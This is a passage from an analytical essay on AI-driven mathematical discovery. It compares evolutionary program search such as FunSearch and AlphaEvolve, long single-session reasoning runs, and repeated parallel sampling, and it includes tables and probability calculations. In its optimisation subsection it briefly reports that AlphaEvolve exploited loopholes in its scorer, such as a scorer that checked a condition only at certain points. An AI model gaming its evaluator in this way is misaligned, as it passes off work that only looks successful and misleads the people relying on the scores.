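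None of these experiments directly measures whether a model's sense of what is promising carries over from one session to the next. The closest evidence is the low accuracy of Kosmos's interpretations, which suggests that a good record of results doesn't guarantee good judgment about what they mean. A model can write down that the bipartite case looks promising, but in the next session it can't easily tell whether that was a passing guess or a conclusion drawn from many small failures elsewhere. If the notes also list those failures, the model can weigh them again, but it has to do so in every session because its earlier conclusions haven't changed its first guesses.

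## Stored programs and evolutionary search

In Orlanski's tests, code got more tangled each time an agent extended it. Evolutionary program search keeps many versions of a program instead of one, so a bad change does no lasting damage. A computer scores every version, and a model builds on the ones that do well. The model's weights usually stay fixed, so any progress the system retains is in the stored programs.

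### How the search works

To start, a person supplies a scorer, which is code that turns any candidate solution into a number, and a first program, which can be crude. The system then repeats four steps:

1. Pick one or more programs from the store, usually favouring high scores.
2. Show them to a model and ask for a better version.
3. Run the new program and score what it produces.
4. Add it to the store if it works, removing weaker programs when the store is full.

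Each request to the model starts a new session, so the model can learn about earlier rounds only from the selected programs. These programs must fit in its context window along with the instructions. Google Cloud's *Context and prompt configuration* advises users of one such system to stay under 200,000 tokens because the model suggests worse changes above that.

If the system always picked the best program, the store would soon fill with near-copies of it. Designers therefore often divide the store into "islands" that develop separately. The system occasionally empties the weaker islands and restarts each with a copy of a good program from a stronger one. Another method, MAP-Elites, sorts programs by some feature other than their score and keeps the best of each kind.

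Suppose the problem is to fit five equal circles into a square with sides of length 1, and the score is the circles' radius. The run below is invented, though each score is correct for its layout. The store keeps the best program that places circles in rows and the best one that uses diagonals.

| Round | Programs shown | New program | Score | Store afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | A: five circles side by side | 0.100 | A |
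| 1 | A | B: five circles along one diagonal | 0.131 | A, B |
| 2 | A | C: five cells of a three-by-three grid | 0.167 | B, C |
| 3 | B and C | D: one circle in each corner and one in the middle | 0.207 | C, D |

D is the best possible layout. It spreads the circles across the square like C and places them on the diagonals like B. C came from A, which a store with room for only the top program would have dropped after round 1.

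Suppose the model had also tried enlarging B's circles to 0.150 in round 2 without moving them. The circles would overlap, and the scorer would reject the program. A system that stores only working programs would keep no record of the failed attempt, so a later session could easily repeat it.

### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain et al., 2023) introduced Google DeepMind's FunSearch four months after Patel asked Amodei why models had made no discoveries. The researchers applied it to the cap set problem, which asks how many points you can choose from a grid with three positions in each direction without any three lying on a line. A line that leaves one side of the grid re-enters on the other. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, larger than any known before.

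The model wrote only a short function to rank the points. A fixed program then added points in that order, skipping any that would complete a line. FunSearch used a small, fast model and sampled it around a million times. Even so, only 4 of 140 runs reached 512, according to the supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023).

The researchers also learned from the stored programs. They noticed that one program, for a related problem, treated the coordinates very symmetrically. When they restricted later searches to solutions with that symmetry, FunSearch solved a larger case that it had failed on before.

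AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, can change whole files of code. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report that it needs thousands of samples where FunSearch needed millions. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement on a 1969 method in this setting. The search program behind its matrix results needed 15 changes. AlphaEvolve can make something like the step-by-step progress that Tao thought AI tools lacked, provided a scorer can measure that progress.

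For most mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve writes programs that search for solutions instead of writing the solutions directly. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best solution so far, so one slow request to a model can lead to millions of quick trials. The system keeps both the programs and the best solution. Early programs tend to make large improvements from a rough start, and later ones make fine adjustments.

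Other groups have since built open versions of AlphaEvolve, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. *EvoX* (2026) has a model rewrite the rules for choosing stored programs during the search.

### A test on 67 problems

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, by Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and a fourth researcher (2025), reports the largest published test of AlphaEvolve in mathematics. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of the 67 problems and improved on it in several. The paper gives no overall percentages, but Novikov's team reported matching the best known result on about 75% of an earlier set of more than 50 problems and beating it on about 20%. Many of the matched results were probably already the best possible.

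The researchers spent up to a few hours on average preparing a problem, but what they put into the prompt made a large difference. One problem was to find small sets of points, called Nikodym sets, in a plane with *q*² points. AlphaEvolve's first sets left out only about *q*·log *q* of the points. The researchers then told it that a set leaving out about *q*^(3/2) was possible, without saying how to build one, and it eventually found several such sets.

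AlphaEvolve always did much better when its user was an expert on the problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and scores would guide the system to valid solutions. Some of the understanding that a long project needs therefore built up in the people running the searches.

### What the store leaves out

A stored program records how to get a result and how good the result was, but usually not why a change worked. *EvoMem* (2026) notes that this knowledge stays implicit in the programs and logs. Some reasons are preserved in code comments. AlphaEvolve's matrix program, for example, includes a comment that smaller starting values should encourage solutions with fewer multiplications.

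Evolutionary search keeps less information about failures than about successes. FunSearch discards programs that crash or give invalid answers, and even a valid score can fail to show how a program went wrong. Kepler's circle and narrow ellipse were useful failures because their errors in predicting Mars's position were similar in size but opposite in direction. A scorer that measured only the size of the error would have rated them about equally. AlphaEvolve can store a program's output along with its score, which would help in a case like this.

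Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues examined 121 runs of four systems in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026). In a typical run, about 30% of the lines that the model added were exact copies of lines it had deleted from an ancestor of the same program, usually about five rounds earlier. The share grew over time in 118 of the runs. Some of this repetition may be harmless, since a line that was wrong in one version can be right in another, but the researchers suggest showing the model what it has already deleted.

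Each run lasted 100 rounds, but the best program was typically only six steps from the first one on mathematical problems and four on programming contests. Most rounds went into branches that contributed nothing to the final result. Much of the late progress came from adjusting numbers in the programs. Pelleriti and colleagues took mathematical programs from the middle of runs and tuned their constants with ordinary optimisation software, using 24 tests for each program. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best score from the whole run.

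### Written lessons and training

A system can store reasons as well as programs. According to *REFLEX* (2026), EoH develops ideas in words alongside its code, and ReEvo writes short- and long-term reflections to guide later changes. *EvoMem* records successful changes as cards and shows the model the relevant ones in later runs.

*SEDIMA* (Abaskohi, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou, 2026) also collects lessons across different problems. With 100 programs per run, adding the lessons improved average results by 5.5% on one set of programming tasks and 6.6% on another. With OpenEvolve, the search matched its earlier best results in 32.3% fewer rounds. These gains are useful, but they suggest that a lack of written lessons was not the main limit on the search in these tasks.

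*ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) instead trains the model during the search. One task was to pack 26 circles of any size into a square, scored by the sum of their radii. A model with 1.5 billion weights averaged 2.35 after 200 steps with training, but only 2.10 after 600 steps without it. A more capable model with 8 billion weights averaged close to the best known result both with and without training, and the two averages differed only in the fifth decimal place.

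Training did not make up for the lack of stored programs. When Wang's team trained the model but made it start from the first program every time, it did worse than an untrained model with the store. TTT-Discover reported a similar result on its chip task. The size of the store also mattered. A store of 70 programs led to faster progress at first, but one with room for 10,000 did better in long runs because it preserved more variety.

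ThetaEvolve also gives early evidence that learning from one problem can help with another, a question TTT-Discover left open. The researchers trained the small model on circle packing, froze its weights and tested it on new problems. Its results were clearly better on average than the original model's, and often as good as those from training on the new problem. The model had probably learned how to improve programs rather than any new mathematics, but it could still use that skill on other problems.

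### Where the improvement comes from

The FunSearch and AlphaEvolve papers both report tests of their systems with parts removed. FunSearch's test used one problem and five runs of each version. AlphaEvolve's used matrix multiplication and the kissing problem (how many equal spheres can touch a central one). Both tests included a version in which the model always started from the first program, to measure the value of storing programs.

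Neither test measures what a simpler method could do with the same money. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, gave ShinkaEvolve and two simple methods $20 each on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems, using Google's Gemini 2.5 models throughout. The first simple method asked for many separate programs and kept the best. The second worked in batches and showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully, whatever their scores.

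| Test | Stored programs | Model | Problem setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | Succeeded in 2 of 5 runs with them, 0 of 5 without | 0 of 5 with a different model | 0 of 5 without a ready-made outline of the program |
| AlphaEvolve | Significant gain on both problems | Significant gain over a small model alone | Significant gain from background in the prompt |
| Gideoni and colleagues | ShinkaEvolve beat separate attempts on 5 of 9 problems and lost on 2 | Same family throughout | A new formulation helped far more than any search method |

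The difference between two successes and none in five runs could easily be chance, but FunSearch's average scores also suggested that the store and the outline were especially important. Novikov and colleagues present AlphaEvolve's results as curves and do not state how much of the gain came from each part.

In Gideoni's test, the second simple method did at least as well as ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems. It beat separate attempts on four problems, tied on three and did worse on two. Showing the model earlier programs therefore seems to have helped a little, even without choosing the best ones. But ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, and another run might have changed some of these results.

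Gideoni's team reformulated an inequality problem on which AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods had all lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The new formulation made the search easier and covered more functions. With it, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482, an improvement roughly twenty times as large. Expert advice in the prompt also helped ShinkaEvolve, which found its best known circle packing in all three runs with the advice and in one of three without it.

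These findings conflict less than they seem to. FunSearch's small model could rarely write an excellent program in one attempt, so it needed stored programs to improve on. A newer model may write a near-record program from scratch, particularly when the program can rely heavily on existing optimisation software. Stored programs should matter most when a good solution takes many successive improvements to reach, as it probably did in TTT-Discover's chip task. On the kissing problem in 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve reached 593 spheres, while none of the $20 methods got past 438. But AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more background information, so its stored programs may not explain the gap.

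### Optimisation or inquiry

The search needs a fast scorer because it scores thousands of programs. Scoring 10,000 programs at 100 seconds each takes about twelve days on one processor, or under three hours on a hundred. If a referee had to spend a day on each program, scoring them all would take 27 years.

The score also has to distinguish attempts that almost succeed from those that don't come close. One of Georgiev's problems was to arrange cylinders so that every pair touches. A scorer that counts contacts treats two cylinders that almost touch the same as two that are far apart. When the researchers scored distances instead, the search was faster and more successful. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) similarly warns that without a smooth score, the search tends to stall or exploit loopholes in the scorer. AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited such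 loopholes, for example when a scorer checked a condition only at certain points.

For the lemma about graphs, a system could search for graphs that avoid the forbidden pattern and have as many edges as possible. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) describes such a search for a problem closely related to the bipartite case. Counting edges takes little computation, and the count measures how good a graph is. Each graph would show that the constant *C* has to be at least a certain size, but no collection of graphs could prove that one value of *C* is large enough for every graph that avoids the pattern. If the system wrote Lean proofs of the lemma instead, nearly every attempt would score zero.

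Evolutionary search is therefore closer to sustained optimisation than to sustained inquiry. It retains progress because later attempts start from earlier partial results, but a person chooses the question and the measure of success, and neither changes during the usual loop. People also found the better formulation of the inequality and noticed the symmetry in FunSearch's program. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve excels at finding constructions within reach of current mathematics, but is probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new insights.

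AlphaEvolve came closest to inquiry when the researchers asked it for a method that works at every size. They tested this on Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, and scored each program on many sizes at once. AlphaEvolve found new general constructions in three dimensions, but the explanation of why one of them worked came from another Google system, Deep Think, which proved a formula for its size. AlphaProof then translated the proof into Lean.

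## Hours of reasoning in place of years of thought

AlphaEvolve needs a score for how close each attempt came, and proofs rarely have one. A model that reasons in text can still work on a proof, because it can reread a failed step and assess what went wrong. The fifth premise is that longer reasoning of this kind can't substitute for the understanding a person builds over years. The best evidence on this comes from the second half of 2026, much of it from a single OpenAI release.

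### Reasoning text as working memory

A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of computation before producing the next one. It can do more by writing down intermediate results and reading them back. To multiply 47 by 86, for example, it can write that 47 × 80 is 3,760 and 47 × 6 is 282, and then it only has to add the two to get 4,042. In a proof, the text can hold partial results, cases still to check and reasons for dropping an approach. During a run, the text serves the same purpose as a mathematician's short-term memory and scrap paper.

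A long run can exceed this memory. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a test on open problems in which each attempt may use a million tokens of output, and the model summarises its context when necessary. It then works from the summary, much as a new session works from notes, so one very long run can resemble several short ones with good notes.

### The October release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*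 states that an average result used roughly as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive chat service.

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, went through the release four days later:

| | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Problems given to the model | About 4,000 | |
| Problems with a result | 372 | 9% of those given |
| Fully solved | About 234 | 63% of the 372 |
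| Solved in special cases | About 100 | 27% of the 372 |
| With a complete Lean proof | About 156 | 42% of the 372 |
| Settled by a counterexample | 78 | 21% of the 372 |
| With the prompt published | 10 | 3% of the 372 |

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within 24 hours because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Fourteen others needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

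Some of the solved problems had occupied people for most of their working lives. The release includes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems no practical algorithm can find even slightly better approximations than the known ones. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. Willison (2026) quotes a comment by Jake Boggan, who had spent thousands of hours over 24 years on another of the problems, Barnette's conjecture about routes through certain graphs. Boggan had enjoyed the work, and the news made him sad.

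If OpenAI's description is accurate, the model solved many well-known problems in one session each. This counts against the first premise, that breakthroughs rest on years of retained progress, and against the fifth, since the model had little besides its training and a few hours of reasoning. Incubation can't explain the solutions either, because the model had no breaks.

The evidence has some gaps. OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten results. For the other 362, outsiders can't check whether the prompt contained a useful hint or an earlier partial result. The proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis did not come from the standard procedure, and Leech suspects it took far more than three hours.

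Some of the papers also build on each other. One settles a version of Hilbert's tenth problem by showing that no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. That proof depends on two other new results in the release, and four other papers cite the quasi-Riemann proof. The release has nearly two manuscripts per problem, so a single run may have written several related papers. But some runs may also have received results from others, in which case progress would have carried over between runs as ordinary written text.

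Moshkovitz's first impressions of the Unique Games proof bear on the fourth premise, about new concepts. According to Aaronson, she found the paper horribly written and full of irrelevant citations. She also found that the proof uses a strange recursive method to construct an entirely new error-correcting code, in place of the two codes that specialists would have expected. Whether a new code counts as a new concept is debatable, but the model could not have looked it up. This proof differs in that respect from the quasi-Riemann one, where experts recognised nearly all the ingredients.

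### What an hour of machine time contains

"Three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking" refers to an amount of computing, which may not take three hours of actual time. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that it uses 1 to 20 million tokens and costs $100 to $1,000. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August, reports that the tokens needed to solve ten problems would have cost about $2,000, or roughly $200 per problem.

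One million tokens fill 2,500 pages, and 20 million fill 50,000. At ten pages of working a day, a person would need 250 working days to write the equivalent of one million tokens and about twenty years to write the equivalent of 20 million. The model may therefore have done years' worth of written reasoning on each problem in a short calendar time. A run of 20 million tokens would also be 20 times the size of a one-million-token window, so the model would have to summarise its work or divide it among several windows.

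The comparison is rough and could be off in either direction. People do much of their thinking without writing anything, and one page by an experienced mathematician may replace fifty pages of a model's trial and error. Mathematicians also sleep, teach and work on other things, so Boggan spent only thousands of hours on the conjecture over 24 years.

Preparation is even harder to compare. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* dates the start of training for the model that solved Navier–Stokes to 28 August, and by 21 September the model had resolved more than 100 open problems. A mathematician needs decades to get that far, but those few weeks of training used an enormous amount of computing and drew on the written work of many generations. If OpenAI also trained the model on its own attempts at open problems, the weights may have carried something useful from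 one problem to the next, although each session began with an empty context.

### The other nine in ten

The model got no publishable result on about 3,600 of the problems. Someone who accepts the fifth premise could say that these need accumulated understanding, and that the 372 where it succeeded were the low cliffs in Tao's mountain range. This explanation may be partly true, but it concedes a lot, because it counts the Unique Games Conjecture among the low cliffs.

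There are other explanations. The remaining problems may need longer proofs, in which case more hours might be enough. A statement may be false but have no counterexample that anyone could find, or the model may have started badly and would do better on a second try. The success rate also depends on which problems were chosen and how much computing was used on each. Leech and colleagues contrast the 9% with a 45% rate in an earlier OpenAI announcement.

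To find out, OpenAI could take a few hundred of the failures and divide them into three groups with the same total computing. The first would get a single run ten times as long, the second would get ten fresh runs with nothing saved, and the third would get ten runs that pass on notes. If only the runs with notes did well, it would mean the model had lacked retained progress across sessions. We can't tell from the three-hour average, because it covers only the runs that led to a result. If the failed runs were much longer, extra time had already stopped helping.

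One hint comes from a conjecture that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis published in 2009. It concerns polynomials whose variables are bits, each 0 or 1, and whose value always lies between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit is the squared change in the polynomial's value when that bit flips, averaged over all inputs. In 0.1 + 0.5*x*₄ + 0.2*x*₁*x*₂ + 0.1*x*₃, for example, *x*₄ has influence 0.25, *x*₁ and *x*₂ have 0.02 each, and *x*₃ has 0.01. According to the conjecture, some bit always has an influence of at least a fixed power of *v*/*d*, where *v* is the polynomial's variance and *d* its degree, however many bits there are. If the conjecture is true, a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs.

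Aaronson (2026) writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that he was surprised the conjecture was missing from the October release. He assumed OpenAI had tried it, and wondered whether it was so much harder than the problems the model had solved. A month later, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) describes a research system that ran copies of a non-public Anthropic model and completed a proof on the third day, which was checked in Lean. PSI then ran the system on related open problems, and in the process the system improved the result twice.

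If Aaronson is right that OpenAI's model had failed, a longer run solved a problem that a standard run did not. But the two companies used different models, and PSI added its own software. Aaronson does not know how much that software contributed. The system may have kept notes or intermediate results over those days, so the case is better evidence for the value of long work on one problem than for the value of long reasoning in one context window.

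The proof also builds on earlier human work. PSI credits ideas by Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang and David Reimer, among others, and a group at Stanford had proved an important special case that August. Aaronson mentions experts and graduate students who built whole research programmes around the conjecture, and thinks people would very likely have proved it given some more years. So the system skipped the years that one more person or group would have needed to put this accumulated work together.

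### "Take a real stab"

Few successful runs of this kind come with a record of how they went, but Anthropic published an unusually full one in August 2026 for a result about the zeta function. Under the Riemann hypothesis, all the zeros of this function that determine the primes lie on one vertical line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of these zeros, and an unreleased version of Claude raised the figure to 67.2%.

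Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, had asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. Anthropic reports that Claude first generated and tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner told it to try again, and Claude spent a day and a half directing about 60 subagents, copies of the model that each had their own context and tasks. They ran 2,400 commands, wrote hundreds of short programs, tested ideas against known zeros and reviewed each other's work. Sumner contributed little beyond messages such as "keep going", which seem to have helped Claude overcome its initial doubt that it could make progress.

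This took two sessions and 31 million output tokens, or about 77,000 pages. Much of the mathematics was already in the literature. Hugh Montgomery assumed the hypothesis was true when he developed techniques for studying the zeros in 1973, and later papers showed how to use them without that assumption. Claude combined that work with a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri. In Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, the mathematician James Maynard says the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that the result seems to provide one. He sees no route from these methods to the full hypothesis.

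In March, Tao said that models were very bad at making partial progress or finding intermediate goals. Here Claude failed at the task it was given, found a smaller task in the same area and finished it.

### An idea that changed direction

Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* records the work of one subagent, which worked for 3 hours and 34 minutes on the night of 3 August and reached the first version of the result, that at least half of the zeros lie on the line.

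The copy of Claude in charge had written the subagent's instructions, which concerned a quadratic form that mathematicians can calculate from either the zeros or the primes. The form splits into independent directions, some positive and some negative. Each zero on the line adds one positive direction. Zeros off the line come in pairs, and each pair adds one positive and one negative direction. The plan was to limit how many zeros could lie off the line by counting the negative directions using only the primes.

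The subagent spent its first seven minutes reading files from three earlier subagents that had all reported failure. One of them had found dozens of negative directions, which had suggested the plan. At 22:18, after writing nothing for a long time, the new subagent wrote that its predecessor had analysed the wrong object and that there was "nothing to fit". The right object has no negative directions in the range where anyone can calculate them, because all the zeros in that range are known to lie on the line.

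The subagent built the calculation anyway, and the first test showed 33 negative directions. A more reliable count showed none, so the 33 had come from rounding errors. Its next program, written at 22:31, included a column that was not in the instructions, and the subagent did not explain it. The column gave the share of directions that could be proved positive from just two totals.

At 23:48 the subagent wrote out a new argument that counted positive directions instead of negative ones. Suppose there are 100 zeros, with *a* of them on the line and *b* pairs off it:

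- Every zero is in one group or the other, so *a* + 2*b* = 100.
- The number of positive directions is at most *a* + *b*.
- If there are at least 75 positive directions, then *a* + *b* ≥ 75, so *b* ≤ 25 and *a* ≥ 50.

So if there are at least three-quarters as many positive directions as zeros, at least half of the zeros are on the line. The three-quarters comes from the two totals in the extra column. Each direction has a size, called an eigenvalue, which is negative for negative directions. Squaring the sum of the eigenvalues and dividing by the sum of their squares gives a minimum for the number of positive directions. For example, if the eigenvalues add up to 100 and their squares add up to 133, at least 10,000/133 of the eigenvalues are positive, or about 75. Both sums can be calculated from the primes alone, without knowing where the zeros are.

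The subagent then tested the prediction of 0.750 numerically and got 0.766 and 0.762. It wrote a version of the proof for hostile referees and listed the ways the proof might be wrong, starting with "Too strong to be new". The copy of Claude in charge expected the result to be wrong. Referees examined it, and the next morning another run raised the half to two-thirds.

The new argument came ninety minutes after the subagent had ruled out the original plan, and it used the form the subagent had built for that plan. Similarly, Kepler's failed orbits narrowed down where the right one could lie, and Wiles's work on one failed method helped him rescue another. The record therefore supports part of the first premise, because the result did rest on retained progress. But the model accumulated that progress in a single night and kept it in files and in its context window.

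The transcript is limited evidence because it leaves out the model's private reasoning. The most important steps follow gaps of twenty minutes or more, so the transcript doesn't show where the idea of counting positive directions came from. Claude wrote the explanatory notes afterwards. The instructions also gave the goal, which was to find out whether this route could show that some positive share of the zeros lies on the line, but they didn't suggest how.

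### What people and models gain from more time

If people accumulate understanding and models do not, extra hours should help people more. The evaluation group METR found this pattern in an early test, *RE-Bench* (2024), which has seven open-ended tasks in AI research, such as making a program for a graphics chip run faster. With two hours in total, the best AI agents scored four times as high as human experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents.

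That is weaker evidence for the fifth premise than it looks, because the longer budgets covered several separate attempts, of which only the best counted. The experts worked for eight hours at a time, so 32 hours meant four attempts rather than four days of growing understanding. The lead at 32 hours may come as much from the variety among experts as from anything one of them learned. The agents were also far weaker than those of 2026, and most of their attempts could not usefully have run for days.

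More recently, OpenAI estimated how often its agents complete real research tasks without help, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate was 46% in October, twice the rate in March. Success varied widely by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. These rates sort tasks by how long a person would need, so they show that agents can now do longer pieces of work, but they don't measure how much an agent would gain from a second day on a task it had failed.

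A person who has worked on a problem for months should also have a better sense of what to try next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tests this in AI research with eight open-ended tasks. A person or a model decided what to test and what to conclude, and the same coding agent ran every experiment. Claude Opus 5.5 used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of the 24 experts on each task. Models' efficiency on this test had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

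So a model can choose experiments well without years of laboratory work. The result is weaker evidence about problems where a researcher needs the first hundred experiments just to learn what to ask, because a test with a fixed task already specifies the question.

### Slower kinds of evidence

Mathematics suits long runs because a model can find out quickly whether it is wrong. The zeta subagent tested its ideas against known zeros within minutes, and Lean can check a lemma as soon as the model has written it formally. A model can therefore fail hundreds of times in an afternoon and learn something from each failure while it is still in context. Much of AI research also gives quick feedback, as long as the experiments are small.

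In biology, it may take a three-month experiment to answer one question. Generating more tokens doesn't make the experiment faster, and reasoning without new data may only lead further from the truth. Kosmos, the research system that analysed the cooled mice, made most of its mistakes when interpreting its results, and no proof checker could have caught those errors during the run.

Slow experiments also bring back the problem of memory. Suppose a project needs twelve experiments in a row, each lasting a month and depending on the last. The model might need only three hours of reasoning after each one, or 36 hours in total, spread over a year. It would have to resume the project eleven times, and more than one version of the model would probably work on it. A three-hour proof needs no memory beyond the run, but this project would depend on how well the model's notes preserved the reasons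 for each experiment.

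## Many parallel attempts in place of depth

A company that can't wait for one long run can start many at once. In repeated sampling, fresh sessions attempt the same problem without sharing results, and the company keeps any attempt that succeeds. If enough attempts could solve any hard problem, models would need no memory, and the fifth premise would be false.

### The chance of at least one success

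Let *p* be the chance that one attempt solves the problem. An attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so if the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

For a problem with *p* = 0.01, this gives:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 100 | 63% |
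| 300 | 95% |
| 459 | 99% |

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, a hundred attempts will all fail more than a third of the time, but 459 give a 99% chance of at least one success. At $200 each, roughly what OpenAI's ten problems in August cost in tokens, 459 attempts would come to about $92,000, which a company could easily afford. If the chance per attempt is one in a million, 10,000 attempts have only a 1% chance of producing a success, and a 99% chance takes about 4.6 million attempts.

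### Attempts that fail together

In practice, parallel attempts all come from the same weights and usually start from the same prompt, so they tend to try the same ideas, such as proving the lemma about graphs by induction. If the proof needs an idea that the model rarely has, nearly all the attempts will miss it.

*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) compares attempts at one problem to people from one household in a survey, who resemble each other more than strangers do. In its analysis, all attempts at a problem share the same success rate, but that rate can differ between problems. The average success rate over many problems can therefore be a very misleading guide to what more attempts will achieve. Suppose a model solves 1% of 100 problems on its first try. If every problem has *p* = 0.01, a hundred attempts at each should solve about 63 of them. But if ten problems have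 *p* = 0.1 and the other ninety have *p* = 0, a hundred attempts at each will almost certainly solve the ten, and further attempts will never solve any of the other ninety.

Bay and Yearick prove that the formula gives an upper limit when used with an average success rate. They also measured how far the results fell below that limit in records of an earlier experiment, in which a small Llama 3 model made 10,000 attempts at each of a set of competition problems. The model was right 27% of the time on average and solved 98% of the problems at least once. If every problem had been equally hard, 13 attempts at each would have been enough to reach 98%.

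Later attempts solve fewer new problems because the easy ones are solved first. In one model that Bay and Yearick use, the unsolved share after *k* attempts shrinks roughly in proportion to *k*^(−*α*), where a smaller *α* means more very hard problems. With *α* = 0.5, halving the unsolved share takes four times as many attempts, so going from 100 attempts to 400 would halve it, and halving it again would take 1,600.

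They also compared five separate batches of 256 attempts that an even smaller model had made at each of 500 problems. The model's success rate on any one problem hardly changed between batches, as expected under the third premise for a model that saves nothing.

### Problems with almost no chance

*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an earlier finding that results after many attempts depend almost entirely on how many problems have success rates near zero. Whether the model solves an easier problem 25% or 75% of the time makes little difference, because a few attempts will solve it either way. The paper therefore proposes making most attempts on the hardest problems when forecasting how a model will do.

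A problem can have *p* near zero for several reasons. The model may be trying to prove a false statement. The proof may be too long for one run, or it may depend on an idea the model is very unlikely to produce. Saving progress between runs would help most when the proof is long. If the statement is false, someone has to suggest looking for a counterexample. If the proof needs an unlikely idea, a different prompt might help more than another thousand runs with the old one.

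In *Math 2.0*, a talk from October, Tao (2026) describes an "era of proof abundance" but adds that most problems at the frontier of mathematics remain unsolved even with massive computing. That fits OpenAI's release of the same month, in which about nine in ten problems yielded no result. We can't tell from either source how small *p* was on the failures, since a problem with a 1% chance of being solved per attempt would also usually fail on the first attempt.

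Someone also has to pick out the successful attempt. In the records with 256 attempts per problem, the right answer appeared at least once for 88% of the problems, but the most common answer was right for only 45%. When a model's most likely answer is wrong, taking a majority vote over more attempts only selects that wrong answer more reliably. Bay and Yearick conclude that the bottleneck is recognising a right answer rather than producing one. Their data come from small, old models on school and competition mathematics, but the difficulty is general. Lean removes much of it for proofs by checking each attempt, so one valid proof among 10,000 is enough, but a biologist has no such check for 10,000 proposed mechanisms of a disease.

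### What keeping each step is worth

Repeated sampling throws away all of a failed attempt, including the parts that were right. Suppose, as in the example of Tao's cliffs, that a proof has *m* steps and each try at a step succeeds with probability *q*. Starting afresh each time takes about 1/*q*^*m* attempts at the whole proof on average, while keeping each verified step takes about *m*/*q* tries at single steps.

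With ten steps and *q* = 0.1, starting over after every failure takes ten billion attempts on average, while keeping each completed step takes a hundred tries. Doubling the number of steps squares the first number and doubles the second.

Parallel attempts help much more when the agents share what they find. If a hundred agents try the current step at once, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.9^100, more than 99.99%. They would finish the proof in about ten rounds, whereas one agent that kept its steps would need about a hundred. If the hundred agents shared nothing and started over each time, they would need about 100 million rounds.

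The calculation assumes that the steps are equally hard and the attempts are independent, and it leaves out the effort of passing a completed step on. It also assumes that the proof divides into steps. If the difficulty lies in a single idea that each attempt has a one-in-ten-billion chance of finding, failed attempts leave no partial progress to save.

Above all, the solver must be able to recognise a correct step. Proof checkers make this easier. Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) explains that they let people split a problem into pieces, solve them one at a time and put them back together, confident that every piece is correct. But a correct lemma may still be useless. Suppose half of the steps that pass the check lead nowhere, and the solver finds this out only at the end. All ten steps will then be useful in only one chain out of 1,024, so the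 expected number of tries rises from a hundred to about 100,000. That is still far fewer than the ten billion expected for a solver that can't tell good steps from bad ones.

### Tests of length against number

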